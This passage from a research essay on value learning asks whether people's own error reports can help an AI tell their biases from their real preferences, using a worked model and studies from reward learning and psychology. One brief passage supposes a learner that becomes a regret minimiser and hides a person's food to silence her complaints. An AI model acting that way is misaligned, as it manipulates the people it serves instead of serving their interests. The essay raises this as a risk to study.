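A learner can allow for this with exceptions: regret is sincere except in front of the giver, unless the giver is known to like frankness, and so on. But each exception makes the rule longer, and simplicity could help only because "expressions of regret are accurate" was so short. A rule with forty exceptions isn't obviously simpler than the theory that Maya has some odd tastes, or an odd bias that affects what she says. The learner then again has no way to separate complicated biases from real values. Armstrong says that the weaker assumption, that stated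 regret is often accurate, still helps somewhat when combined with simplicity, but that getting the most out of it would take a much better understanding of regret.

Armstrong has been more hopeful elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that simplicity helps once normative assumptions are in place, because it is simpler to suppose that most incidents of shame mean similar things than that each means something different. They want a small collection of normative facts that generalises, so that nobody has to label every incident by hand. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a similar optimistic scenario. In a commenter's summary, designers need few normative assumptions and can label a few examples of bias.

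*Normative assumptions need not be complex*, another of his posts, gives a reason to think that a short rule could be enough. A program could search an artificial agent's source code for three things: a part that scores histories, a part that turns scores into actions, and a guarantee that the agent always acts by running one on the other. If it finds all three, it reports the scoring part as the agent's reward function; otherwise it reports zero. The program can be short even when the reward function it extracts is enormous. So the rule for when to believe Maya may be much shorter than a description of everything she wants. But the example doesn't show that a short rule exists for people, since, as Armstrong says, the program would return zero if it were run on a human brain.

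A learner that relied only on a rule about regret could do harm, even if the rule were accurate. It might become a regret minimiser, trying to reduce how much regret people feel or express. It could then stop Maya's complaints by hiding the eggs and the leftover rice. Armstrong therefore wants other normative assumptions to balance this one. A commenter on his post raises a different problem, imagining someone with "hyperregret disorder" who regrets every choice they make. The regret is sincere, but the learner cannot learn anything from it, because the person would have regretted the other choice too.

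### Asking people which remarks to trust

Armstrong suggests finding out when regret is sincere by asking people meta-questions, such as whether the regret someone expressed in a given situation was likely to be genuine. If the learner assumes the answers are correct, it gets a more detailed picture of regret without anyone having to write down the exceptions.

But Armstrong himself objects that the answers are also things people say. If Maya can mislead the learner about dinner, she can mislead it about whether she was being honest about dinner. Collecting a database of lies and half-truths doesn't help, because a person has to decide which statements belong in it. If the designers hire other people to judge Maya's honesty, the learner relies on their biases instead of hers. Armstrong expects statements about statements to be even less reliable than the originals.

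One response is to stop at some level and trust it. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an older proposal by Armstrong, starts from the preferences that a person's choices reveal and corrects them for bias. Something counts as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one. People's views about their choices overrule the choices, and their views about those views overrule the first views. Armstrong stops three levels above the choices.

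He uses two desserts to show why a single level isn't enough. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser supposedly ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, heard that there was also cherry, and switched to blueberry. Many people would call this irrational and would want to follow the rule that an option they turn down should never affect their choice among the others. Yet a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks that rule, since they would take a different slice if the largest weren't there. People would side with the guest over their own rule. So a person can wrongly condemn a whole class of their own choices, and the learner can find this out only by asking again.

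Stopping after three levels is another normative assumption. The proposal also lets the learner influence the answers, because the learner picks the questions. Armstrong considers restricting the learner to evidence it couldn't have influenced, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. But people don't routinely comment on their choices, so the learner would have to work out what they would have said if asked, and it could still choose the hypothetical questions.

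Armstrong's later research agenda still sorts preferences by level and combines them from the top down. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* objects that the agenda relies too much on parts designed by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features by hand, but much larger models with almost no hand-designed features outperformed their systems. Larger models may well do better here too, but they would still need a normative assumption.

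Armstrong has also suggested giving the learner some categories before it interprets what people say. The designers would choose the emotions that matter to people and the stories people tell about themselves, then train the system to recognise these somewhat better than chance. He illustrates the role of such stories with anchoring. When a random number changes what people will pay in a calm classroom, nearly everyone calls this a bias. If the seller instead insults some buyers and compliments others, Armstrong would bet that some people pay more after a compliment, and he places this between a bias and a reasonable response. If the exchange is broadcast to the public, he considers paying more perfectly rational. People can explain the public case with a story about pride or reputation, but a random number in a classroom has no connection to anything they care about.

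He concedes that this still means asking humans, since people choose the categories and label the examples. But he claims that some ways of asking work better than others, and he suspects that a learner given these categories would be less likely to go badly wrong than one that has to invent its own. That is a plausible hunch about engineering, but it doesn't remove the regress.

### Cues of lying

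Armstrong's most inventive reply, in *Using lying to detect human values*, starts from the fact that people grimace and hesitate when they claim values they plainly don't have. This puzzles him because if no observation can establish what someone values, nobody could catch the lie, and it is unclear why telling it would feel like lying. He answers that people have a model of their own values and use much the same model to interpret others. Their values therefore feel like facts to them, and lying about values triggers the same reactions as lying about facts.

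If so, developers could train a system to detect lies about factual matters and then run it on statements about values. The advantage over meta-questions is that the training labels needn't come from anybody's opinion of the speaker's honesty. If Maya says she was at the office on Tuesday, the door records can show whether she was. The system might even expose the failed liar in the sword example, who would presumably show signs of lying while telling the truth. This approach still needs a normative assumption, which is now that lying about values resembles lying about facts. The developers could test that only by finding out independently what people value.

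The method also detects only deliberate lies. A commenter on the post points out that people who claim values they obviously lack are usually sincere. They believe they are kind or love animals, and they don't notice when they behave otherwise. A lie detector might catch Maya making an excuse to her flatmate, but not if she believed the excuse herself.

### Trusting speech is a theory of mistakes

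Rohin Shah, who wrote a series of posts on value learning, lists the assumptions about regret and lying among several ways around the impossibility proof. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, he adds the option of assuming that inferences from people's words and inferences from their actions should mostly agree, with rules for the cases where they don't. In 2018 he knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts. Inferences from error reports would depend almost entirely on those rules, since people report an error precisely when their words and actions disagree.

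Shah discussed a related proposal with Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment. Dai suggested learning values in two stages. The system would first find out how people want to live while they are still working out what they value. They might ask for a safe, supportive place to think, with other people to talk to and some help from the AI. The system would then learn their values only from lives lived that way.

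Shah replied that this proposal contains a model of human error, in which people may be mistaken in anything they do but not in what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most, but still an assumption that could be false. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but they might be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about.

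Dai answered that he is almost certainly mistaken about how he wants his own life to go. He wants freedom from manipulation only because he doesn't know how to let an AI change his mind safely. If he knew how, he might let it, and avoid the trouble and risk of working out his values alone. Shah agreed that the model is wrong and that a system using it wouldn't learn the true values exactly, but said it might still come close enough for things to go very well.

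The regret assumption is a model of the same kind, in which Maya can be wrong about anything except her own mistakes. Nobody believes this without qualification, so anyone who uses the assumption has to justify it as Shah does, by arguing that it is close enough to the truth.

Mindermann and Armstrong give several reasons to doubt that stated regret is accurate. They cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture also disagree about which choices are rational, some change their minds after hearing an argument, and people are partly unaware of their own biases.

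These findings are a problem for anyone who treats the regret assumption as a definition. Suppose Maya calls last night's order a mistake when the learner first asks about her health, but calls it fine when the learner first asks about her day. If her remarks are evidence, at least one of the answers is wrong, and the learner can look for a reason to prefer the other. If her remarks define what she wants, the learner has changed what she wanted last night by asking its questions in a different order this morning.

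## Fitting a bias model to error reports

A learner that treats Maya's remarks as evidence of what she wants, rather than as the definition of it, has to allow for remarks that are wrong. A first model can do this with two numbers. The hit rate, h, is the share of her real errors that she reports as errors. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of her sound choices that she reports as errors. Assuming that stated regret is always accurate sets f to zero but leaves h unspecified.

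### The choice model and the report model

The choice model is the noisily rational planner with an added term for bias. Let t be 1 on evenings when Maya is tired and 0 on other evenings, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the logistic function, which turns a gap in value into a probability. Then

P(takeaway) = σ(u + ct + bt)

When she is rested, takeaway is worth u more to her than cooking, and tiredness adds c to that difference. Both u and c are part of her reward function. The bias, b, is part of the planner. When she is tired, it makes her more likely to order without making the order any better for her. Her choices give estimates of about −0.85 for u and 2.23 for c + b. The error account sets c to zero, and the effort account sets b to zero.

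The learner also needs a rule for which orders count as errors. Maya orders on 30 per cent of rested evenings even though cooking is usually better for her. Suppose this is because of passing circumstances that the learner can't see, such as an empty fridge, which really do make takeaway the better choice. Then her rested orders are all sound, and a tired order is an error if she wouldn't have placed it without the bias. The share of tired orders that are errors is

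q = 1 − σ(u + c) / σ(u + c + b)

This is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625 on the error account, or 20 of her 32 tired orders, and zero on the effort account.

In the report model, Maya reports an error with probability w = qh + (1 − q)f after a tired order and with probability f after a rested order.

Suppose she reports an error after 12 of the 32 tired orders and 1 of the 18 rested ones. Write s for her probability of ordering on a tired evening and r for a rested one. The joint likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to all her choices and remarks together, is proportional to

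s³²(1 − s)⁸ · r¹⁸(1 − r)⁴² · w¹²(1 − w)²⁰ · f(1 − f)¹⁷

The factors with s and r cover her choices and depend on b and c only through their sum, so the learner's only information about how to divide the 2.23 between b and c comes from w.

Multiplying the factors like this is valid only if Maya's orders are independent, so that ordering on Monday doesn't make her more likely to order on Tuesday. The chance that she reports an order as an error must depend only on whether it was one, and not on cold food, her flatmate's mood, her tiredness or her previous remarks. The learner also has to know from another source, such as a sleep tracker, which evenings she was tired.

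### Twelve reports out of thirty-two

The simplest comparison is between the claim that all 32 tired orders were errors and the claim that none were. Let h be 0.5 and f be 0.1. Each report is then five times as likely if the order was an error, and each silence is 5/9 as likely. Twelve reports multiply the odds by 5¹², about 244 million, and twenty silences divide them by about 127,000. The result is about 1,900 to 1 in favour of bias.

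If f is 0.3 and everything else stays the same, a report multiplies the odds by only 5/3 and a silence by 5/7, and the ratio falls to 0.55, which is slightly against bias. Maya reported 37.5 per cent of these orders, which is closer to the 30 per cent expected if all were sound than to the 50 per cent expected if all were errors.

The learner can instead solve for the value of q that makes w equal 0.375, then work back to b. If f is 0.3, q is 0.375. That means she would have ordered on half of all tired evenings if she had chosen soundly, so c is 0.85 and b is 1.39. The remarks let the learner divide the 2.23 between c and b, which it couldn't do from any number of dinners alone. But the division depends heavily on f, as the table shows for h = 0.5.

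| Assumed f | Odds that all 32 were errors, against none | Best estimate of b, out of 2.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,900 to 1 | 2.23 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 to 1 | 2.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.375 | 0.36 to 1 | 0 |

(The estimates assume that tiredness doesn't make cooking more attractive to her. Without that limit, the first row would come out slightly higher. They are also imprecise: in the third row, the best estimate fits only 1.5 times better than no bias at all.)

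The 1,900 to 1 ratio also depends on the remarks being independent. Suppose Maya forms a new verdict only on every fourth tired order and repeats it for the next three. Only 8 of her 32 verdicts are then independent, 3 of those 8 are reports, and the ratio drops to 5³ × (5/9)⁵, or about 6.6 to 1.

If the learner must estimate both rates from these same remarks, the remarks are no longer evidence of how many orders were errors. All 32 orders could be errors with h at 0.375, or none could be errors with f at 0.375, and each remark and each silence would be as likely in one case as in the other. The data fit equally well if 20 of the 32 were errors, with h at 0.54 and f at 0.1.

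The rested evenings seem to solve this problem. If her rested orders were sound, the single report among 18 puts f at about 0.06. On the effort account all 50 takeaways were sound, so one false-alarm rate has to explain both 1 report in the 18 rested orders and 12 in the other 32, and no single rate fits both well. When each account is given its best-fitting rates, the reports are about 37 times as likely under the error account as under the effort account.

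That result assumes Maya is no more prone to false alarms about tired evenings than about rested ones. There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. After a tired evening, she may say "I chose badly" when she means she wishes cooking hadn't been such an effort, and tiredness gives her a ready excuse if her flatmate is annoyed. If we let f be 0.375 after tired orders and 0.06 after rested ones, the effort account again fits exactly as well as the error account.

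### What silence is worth

On the error account, about 20 of Maya's 50 takeaways (40 per cent) were mistakes. If h is again 0.5 and f is again 0.1, she reports 10 of the 20 errors and 3 of the 30 sound orders, so a reported order is an error with probability 10/13, or 0.77. Of the 37 orders she doesn't report, 10 are also errors, so an unreported order is an error with probability 0.27.

A learner that treated her silence as approval would therefore count half of her mistakes as things she wanted. It would do worse on tired evenings, when she made all her mistakes. Under the model, she leaves about 21 of her 32 tired orders unmentioned, and 10 of those are errors, so the odds that an unmentioned tired order was a mistake are close to even.

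The learner should not accept every report either. Three of the 13 are false alarms, and if it removed those orders from its evidence about her tastes, it would lose three occasions when she really was better off with takeaway. It would do better to count each order as partly an error, in proportion to the probability that it was one.

### Swapping the labels

If we now drop the assumption that rested orders are sound, the only question is which of the 50 takeaways were errors. If 30 were, and Maya reports 10 per cent of those (3 orders) and 50 per cent of the 20 sound orders (10 orders) as mistakes, she still makes 13 reports. But a reported order is now an error with probability 0.23, and an unreported one with probability 0.73.

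Swapping "error" with "sound choice" and h with f does not change the remarks the model predicts, whatever the numbers. Statisticians call this label swapping. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, describe it as a general feature of models that sort things into hidden classes. They consider it good enough for most practical purposes to settle everything in a model except the names of its classes. That is reasonable for someone sorting bacteria into unknown populations, who can look at the groups afterwards and name them, but a value learner needs to find out which class contains the errors.

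We can choose between the two versions by assuming that h is greater than f, meaning that Maya is more likely to call a choice a mistake when it was one than when it was sound. This is much weaker than assuming that her stated regret is accurate, since she may still miss most of her errors and raise plenty of false alarms. It is still a normative assumption, because her remarks fit both versions equally well. It also excludes a person who regrets everything, for whom h and f are both 1 and a report carries no information.

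It doesn't determine h, f or the share of orders that are errors, because the overall rate of reporting gives only one equation for these three unknowns. Thirteen reports in 50 orders could mean 20 errors with the rates above, 13 errors that were all reported and no false alarms, or no errors and a false-alarm rate of 0.26.

### Adding more witnesses

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model for a similar problem. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their model treats the truth as hidden and assumes that the raters' answers are independent given the truth. Companies that pay many people to label images and text have since used it widely to combine the labels.

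*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods that grew out of it. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true label. For a yes-or-no question the table has only two free numbers, which for Maya are h and f. The usual way to fit the model is expectation maximization, which alternates between two steps. The algorithm uses its current estimates of the rates to compute the probability that each item belongs to each class, then uses those probabilities to estimate the rates again.

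With Maya as the only rater, this accomplishes nothing. If the algorithm starts from 40 per cent errors, h = 0.5 and f = 0.1, and is given her 13 reports, it assigns an error probability of 0.77 to each reported order and 0.27 to each unreported one. These add up to 20 errors, 10 of them reported, and 3 reports among 30 sound orders, so the new estimates are the same as the old ones. The swapped version would also have stayed the same. So does any starting guess that predicts the right number of reports, and any other guess reaches such a point after one round. A researcher could easily mistake the output for a finding, even though it depends on the starting guess.

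More signals help. With k yes-or-no signals, the model has 2k + 1 unknowns (a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each signal, plus the share of errors). The pattern of agreement between the signals gives 2ᵏ − 1 independent numbers for estimating them.

| Signals | Unknowns | Numbers the data supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

Allman and colleagues use a theorem of Kruskal's to prove that the counts from three conditionally independent yes-or-no signals are enough to determine a model with two hidden classes, apart from swapping the two classes' labels and a negligible set of exceptions. The exceptions include signals that are equally common in both classes. With only two signals, more than one model can match the counts.

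Suppose that for each evening's order the learner has Maya's remark at breakfast, her star rating in the delivery app and her flatmate's opinion. If the three are independent once we know whether the order was an error, the learner can estimate how reliable each one is without ever being told which orders were errors. A majority vote, by contrast, implicitly treats the raters as equally reliable, as Ibrahim and colleagues note.

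A condition like h > f is still needed to name the classes. *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on a system that builds training data from many unreliable sources, considers raters who are equally accurate on both classes, so a rater with accuracy α has a hit rate of α and a false-alarm rate of 1 − α. If average accuracy is above one half, as the paper assumes, the bound on the error rate shrinks exponentially as the number of raters grows. Adding raters would not have this benefit if they were wrong more often than right.

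The independence assumption is the harder problem, because signals can agree for reasons other than error. Suppose that none of Maya's three signals responds to errors and all of them respond to cold food. Each appears after 80 per cent of cold deliveries and 10 per cent of hot ones, and otherwise they are independent. The learner correctly finds two classes of order, with signal rates of 0.8 and 0.1, but it labels the cold deliveries "errors" because every signal is more common in that class. The fitting finds whatever hidden division explains why the signals agree, which need not be the division between good and bad decisions. Guilt about money would lead to the same kind of mislabelling if Maya mentions it at breakfast, rates the order down because of it and has complained about it to her flatmate.

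Observations over time can sometimes replace extra witnesses, but they have the same drawback. In a hidden Markov model, each item's class depends on the class of the one before it, so errors can come in runs. Allman and colleagues prove that with two hidden classes and yes-or-no observations, the joint distribution of three consecutive observations is usually enough to determine the model's parameters, though not which class is which. If Maya's mistakes cluster in bad weeks, her breakfast remarks alone could in principle reveal h and f. But the learner would find anything that comes in runs, which may be the restaurant's bad weeks instead of Maya's mistakes.

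Ibrahim and colleagues also describe models in which some items are harder to label than others. That seems right for Maya, who will notice a mistake more readily when she can see leftovers. But these models have more unknowns, so they need more labels. The researchers add that in subjective areas such as artistic evaluation, there may be no objective true label to recover. Realists and anti-realists about value disagree about whether there is one for Maya's dinners, and the model assumes that one exists.

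### How reward learning has handled bias and reliability

The label swap takes a different form in reward learning, where someone who maximises a reward function behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah and three colleagues tested a remedy on simulated people who searched small grid mazes for rewards. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations.

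The researchers used a neural network as the planner. They first trained it to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted it and the rewards together to fit the biased behaviour. Acting on the inferred rewards earned an average of 86.4 per cent of the maximum, compared with 2.6 per cent when they left out the first step. Like assuming h > f for remarks, starting near rationality adds no data about the person but makes the existing data usable.

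Learning the bias also did better than the standard assumptions of noisy rationality, which earned 79.7 per cent, and perfect rationality, which earned 67.0 per cent. When the learner was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, it reached 89.5 per cent. However, the networks planned imprecisely. For a simulated person with no bias, an exact planning method reached 98.1 per cent, while the two learned planners reached about 86 or 87 per cent. The method also assumes that a person has the same bias across many tasks, which the researchers call a very strong assumption.

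They used simulated people because a simulated person's true rewards are known. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain why asking real people about their rewards would not be a substitute. An experiment could record each person's behaviour, ask them about their reward function, and check whether a bias model can predict one from the other. But the experimenters would still have inferred the reward functions from what people said. If they were wrong about how biases affect those statements, the model would still pass the check and they would never discover their mistake.

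The same objection applies to Maya's case. A designer might fit both accounts to 80 of her evenings and see which better predicts her remarks on the other 20. That would be a fair test of the predictions, but neither account could do better than the other, because the error account with suitable rates predicts the same remarks as the effort account with a false-alarm rate that depends on tiredness.

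In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a learner that assumed mere noise when the person had a systematic bias could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. A rough value of b may therefore be good enough, but these results are less reassuring about f, on which the existence of the bias depends.

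They also found that a bias can be useful once the learner understands it. In one simulation, a driver had one of four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it behaved much the same under all four, so the learner gained almost no information. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, one sort of driver swerved off the road to overtake and the others merged, so the learner gained about as much information as from the answer to one yes-or-no question.

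*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) estimates people's reliability separately for each kind of feedback, using β, the rationality coefficient of the noisily rational planner. At β = 0 a person picks at random, and as β grows they get closer to always picking the best option. Earlier researchers had often used a single β for all kinds of feedback, although showing a robot what to do may be much harder than saying which of two routes is better.

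To estimate β, the researchers told people which reward to pursue and observed how well they pursued it. In a study with seven users, the researchers deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. When someone makes a poor choice, the likelihood that the learner gives to their true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. The same asymmetry applies to Maya's remarks. If f is really 0.3 and the learner assumes 0.1, it reaches odds of 1,900 to 1 in favor of a claim that her remarks would count slightly against under the correct rates. If f is really 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.3, it stays undecided. A learner that doesn't know how often Maya raises false alarms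 should therefore assume that she raises them fairly often.

Designers could calibrate error reports in a similar way, by giving Maya problems with known answers and counting which of her mistakes she notices. They would then have to assume that she notices mistakes about dinner at the same rates, which may not be true. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that a value of β estimated under one reward function carried over well to others when the person was short-sighted, but varied a good deal when the person was unduly optimistic. They also acknowledge that their method requires giving a person a known reward, and designers cannot set how much Maya values a quiet evening.

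### When a language model flags the errors

None of these methods takes a person's own error report as data. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do label individual choices as likely errors, but a language model supplies the labels. Their setting is the training of chatbots on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The language model reads the question, both answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The system then gives that choice its own rationality coefficient:

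β = σ(k(θ − D))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which the system starts to discount a choice heavily, and k sets how abruptly it does so. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.98 for a choice with D = 0.1 and 0.02 for one with D = 0.9.

The judge assesses the answer that the person chose. The researchers argue against assessing only the situation, because some people avoid a bias that affects most others. For Maya, assessing only the situation would mean discounting everything she does when tired, including her sound choices, instead of discounting a particular order.

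When β is near zero, the system ignores the choice. In the model of error reports, if the learner is sure that an order was an error and there were only two options, it infers that cooking was better. Ignoring suspect choices is more cautious, but it loses information when the judge is right.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to bring out biases. Each question had an unbiased answer and a biased one, and the simulated human preferences favoured the biased answer three to one. On the larger set, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time before either kind of training, 1.8 per cent after the usual training with a fixed β, and 67.6 per cent after training with the adjusted β.

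This success depended on the judge's accuracy. The method improved results by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it detected with less than 55 per cent accuracy. For some types, the judge systematically rated the unbiased answer as the more biased one. To correct this label swap, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to determine when to reverse the judge's verdicts.

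They could do so because their questions have right answers. One of their examples describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Nothing comparable shows that Maya should have cooked. The researchers acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend it by saying they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally, which isn't the case for ordering takeaway when tired.

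A learner could still use a language model's judgements as evidence alongside Maya's, but the two would probably not be independent. Horter and colleagues expect language models to be able to recognise biases because they learn to do this from their training text. That text includes much of what people have written about willpower and takeaway food, and Maya has grown up with the same ideas. If both judgements label her order a lapse, they may both come from a common opinion about takeaways, which the learner would count twice.

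## Measuring how often people notice their own mistakes

The value of Maya's remarks depends on her hit rate and her false-alarm rate, and we can't determine either from her remarks alone. When a task has a right answer, an experimenter can measure both. Psychologists have done this since the 1960s for split-second responses, and economists have more recently asked people how sure they are of their answers to harder problems. People notice most of their slips in some simple tasks, but they are as confident in certain reasoning errors as in correct answers.

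### Pressing a key after an error

The usual method is error signalling, which Steinhauser and Yeung (2012), in *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, credit to Rabbitt and colleagues. Participants do a quick task hundreds of times and press an extra key whenever they think they have just got it wrong. The experimenter, who knows the right answers, then compares the signals with them. Rabbitt found that people under time pressure recognise almost all of their occasional errors and can correct them within a few hundred milliseconds, according to Di Gregorio, Maier and Steinhauser, in *Are errors detected before they occur?*

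Steinhauser and Yeung's own task was harder. Eighteen people saw two boxes of black and white dots for 160 milliseconds and pressed a key to show which was brighter. Half a second later the word "error?" appeared, and they pressed the space bar if they thought they had chosen wrongly. They gained two cents for each correct judgment of their response and lost two cents for each incorrect one. Under strong time pressure they chose the wrong box on 33 per cent of trials. They reported 82 per cent of those errors, and wrongly reported 2 per cent of their correct responses as errors.

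People are much worse at noticing errors in their eye movements. In *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors* (2001), Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues told 15 students to look away from a circle that flashed on a screen. A sudden flash attracts the eyes, and the students looked towards it on about 19 per cent of trials. They reported only about 40 per cent of these errors, although a cross appeared each time to show where they should have been looking. They also reported about 2 per cent of their correct movements as errors.

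The 40 per cent figure is rough, partly because the researchers replaced three students who had made too few reported or too few unreported errors. But they cite an earlier experiment by Mokler and Fischer that found 50 per cent. Taylor and Hutton, in *Error awareness and antisaccade performance*, also say that people are typically unaware of a large proportion of their errors in this task.

The students corrected about 97 per cent of their errors with a second eye movement, including nearly all of those they didn't report. An observer who knew where they were supposed to look could therefore have found more errors by watching their eyes than by relying on their reports.

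Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity*, asked people to identify the middle letter in a row of seven and then say whether their answer was correct, wrong or uncertain. When the middle letter was visible, participants called 85 per cent of their errors wrong and were unsure about another 9 per cent. They called only 0.5 per cent of their correct answers wrong. These figures cover 21 of the 33 participants, whom the researchers selected because they were good at detecting errors in another part of the experiment. The whole group may well have noticed a smaller share of its errors.

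| Task | Errors reported | Correct responses reported as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from a flash (Nieuwenhuis and colleagues) | 40% | 1.8% |
| Judging brightness, strong time pressure (Steinhauser and Yeung) | 81.7% | 1.8% |
| Judging brightness, weaker time pressure (Steinhauser and Yeung) | 76.6% | 1.5% |
| Identifying a letter, good detectors only (Dumsky and colleagues) | 85% | 0.5% |

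### Ability and willingness

A low hit rate can mean that someone can't tell their errors from their sound choices, or that they can tell but seldom say so. Steinhauser and Yeung separate these with signal detection theory. They suppose that after each response a person gathers evidence of having made an error and reports one if the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity measures how well the evidence separates errors from correct responses. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width in the two cases, sensitivity is

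d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of its area below it. A person who can't tell errors from correct responses has a d′ of zero. The average in the brightness task was above 3.

The rates used for Maya earlier, h = 0.5 and f = 0.1, give a d′ of 1.28. With the same sensitivity and a lower threshold, she would report 80 per cent of her errors and 33 per cent of her sound choices. If she spoke up only when she was very sure, she would report 20 per cent of her errors and 1.7 per cent of her sound choices. A learner could reduce Maya's false alarms by asking her to mention only clear mistakes, but would then hear about fewer of her errors. But if her sensitivity to some bias is zero, her hit rate and false-alarm rate will be equal at every threshold, and changing the instructions won't help.

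People can detect an error in the brightness task because they keep processing what they saw after pressing the key. Often they reach the right answer a moment later and realise that it conflicts with their response. On this account, errors made with more time should be harder to notice, because the person had gathered stronger evidence for the wrong answer before responding. Participants signalled 77 per cent of their errors when they had more time and 82 per cent when they had less. With only 18 people, that difference could be chance, though an earlier experiment that Steinhauser and Yeung cite found the same pattern.

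People can notice errors this way only if they can reach the right answer. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Dehaene, Posner and Tucker that compared slips, in which people know the right rule but fail to follow it, with mistakes, in which they correctly follow the wrong rule. An early electrical brain signal followed the slips but not the mistakes. Maya may notice at once that she has tapped the wrong dish in the delivery app. But if she chose the dish because of a false belief she still holds, she will probably choose it again when she reconsiders.

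People can also report an error without knowing the right answer if they know a rule for what counts as an error. Dumsky and colleagues told participants that the outer letters always belonged to a different key from the middle one, so pressing the key for the outer letters was wrong. On a third of trials, they hid the middle letter completely. The 21 good detectors still called 82 per cent of these rule-breaking responses errors. The other 12 participants, given the same instructions, caught fewer than 40 per cent.

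Maya may judge her dinners this way. If she believes that ordering takeaway on a weeknight is always a mistake, she can report one without comparing the order with anything she could have cooked. The rule in the experiment was true because the researchers designed the task that way. Nobody has checked Maya's rule, and a learner that accepted her reports would learn it even if it didn't serve her well.

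### Errors that people commit with confidence

The biases that matter to a value learner are more like wrong rules than slips. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, tested 15 well-known reasoning and economic biases on people recruited online. Each problem had one best answer, which participants gave 28 per cent of the time on average. After each problem, 334 of them also stated the percentage chance that their answer was the best one. Their average confidence was 76 per cent when right and 64 per cent when wrong.

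Confidence is an indirect measure of whether people notice their mistakes, since a person who is 90 per cent sure of an answer is unlikely to call it a mistake. For each of 15 biases, Enke and colleagues calculated the correlation between being right and being confident. It ranged from −0.13 to 0.39 and was negative for six of the biases.

| Bias | What people get wrong | Are those who err less confident? |
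|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | They expect past coin flips to affect the next one | Yes (0.39, the strongest link) |
| Exponential growth bias | They underestimate compound interest | Yes |
| Limited recursive reasoning | They stop too early in a problem that needs several steps | Yes |
| Correlation neglect | They treat repeated information as independent | No (close to zero) |
| Average thinking | They use an average tax rate where the rate on the next unit of income matters | No, slightly more confident |
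| Neglect of regression to the mean | They overlook the part that chance plays in an extreme result | No, slightly more confident (−0.13) |

If half of all answers were wrong and people reported half of their answers as errors, a correlation of 0.39 between errors and reports would mean a hit rate of about 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.30. These rates are far worse than those in the key-pressing experiments, even though 0.39 was the highest correlation among the 15 biases. A correlation of −0.13 would mean a hit rate of about 0.43 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.57. People would then be less likely to report errors than sound choices, which would violate the assumption the learner needed to tell the two classes apart.

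The researchers could rule out a true correlation of zero for only two of the six biases with negative correlations, the last two in the table. Each person also did each task just once, so the correlations can only show whether people who fall for a bias are less confident than people who don't. A learner that follows one person, such as Maya, needs data on whether she is less confident on the occasions when she falls for the bias.

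Participants earned nothing for answering the confidence question well, so they may also have answered it carelessly. In a test with stakes, Enke and colleagues gave another 387 people 100 points for each task and let them bet any number of them on their own answers. These people lost whatever they bet on a wrong answer, yet they still bet an average of 47 points on wrong answers, compared with 65 on right ones. The correlation between bets and accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.49 across tasks.

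The researchers suggest that people judge their own answers especially poorly when a problem has a tempting wrong answer. In two tasks, one of them on correlation neglect, about half of all responses were the same answer, and confidence had almost no relation to accuracy. When wrong answers were more scattered, as with compound interest, people who made mistakes tended to be less confident. This fits the account of how people notice slips, since someone drawn to a wrong answer will find it just as tempting when they check. The researchers call the evidence tentative because it comes from only nine tasks and the pattern is noisy.

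Designers probably can't tell by intuition which biases people notice. Enke and colleagues asked 38 people, most of them behavioural or experimental economists, to predict the results. These forecasters overestimated how closely confidence would follow accuracy and underestimated how much the relationship would vary between tasks.

### The bias blind spot

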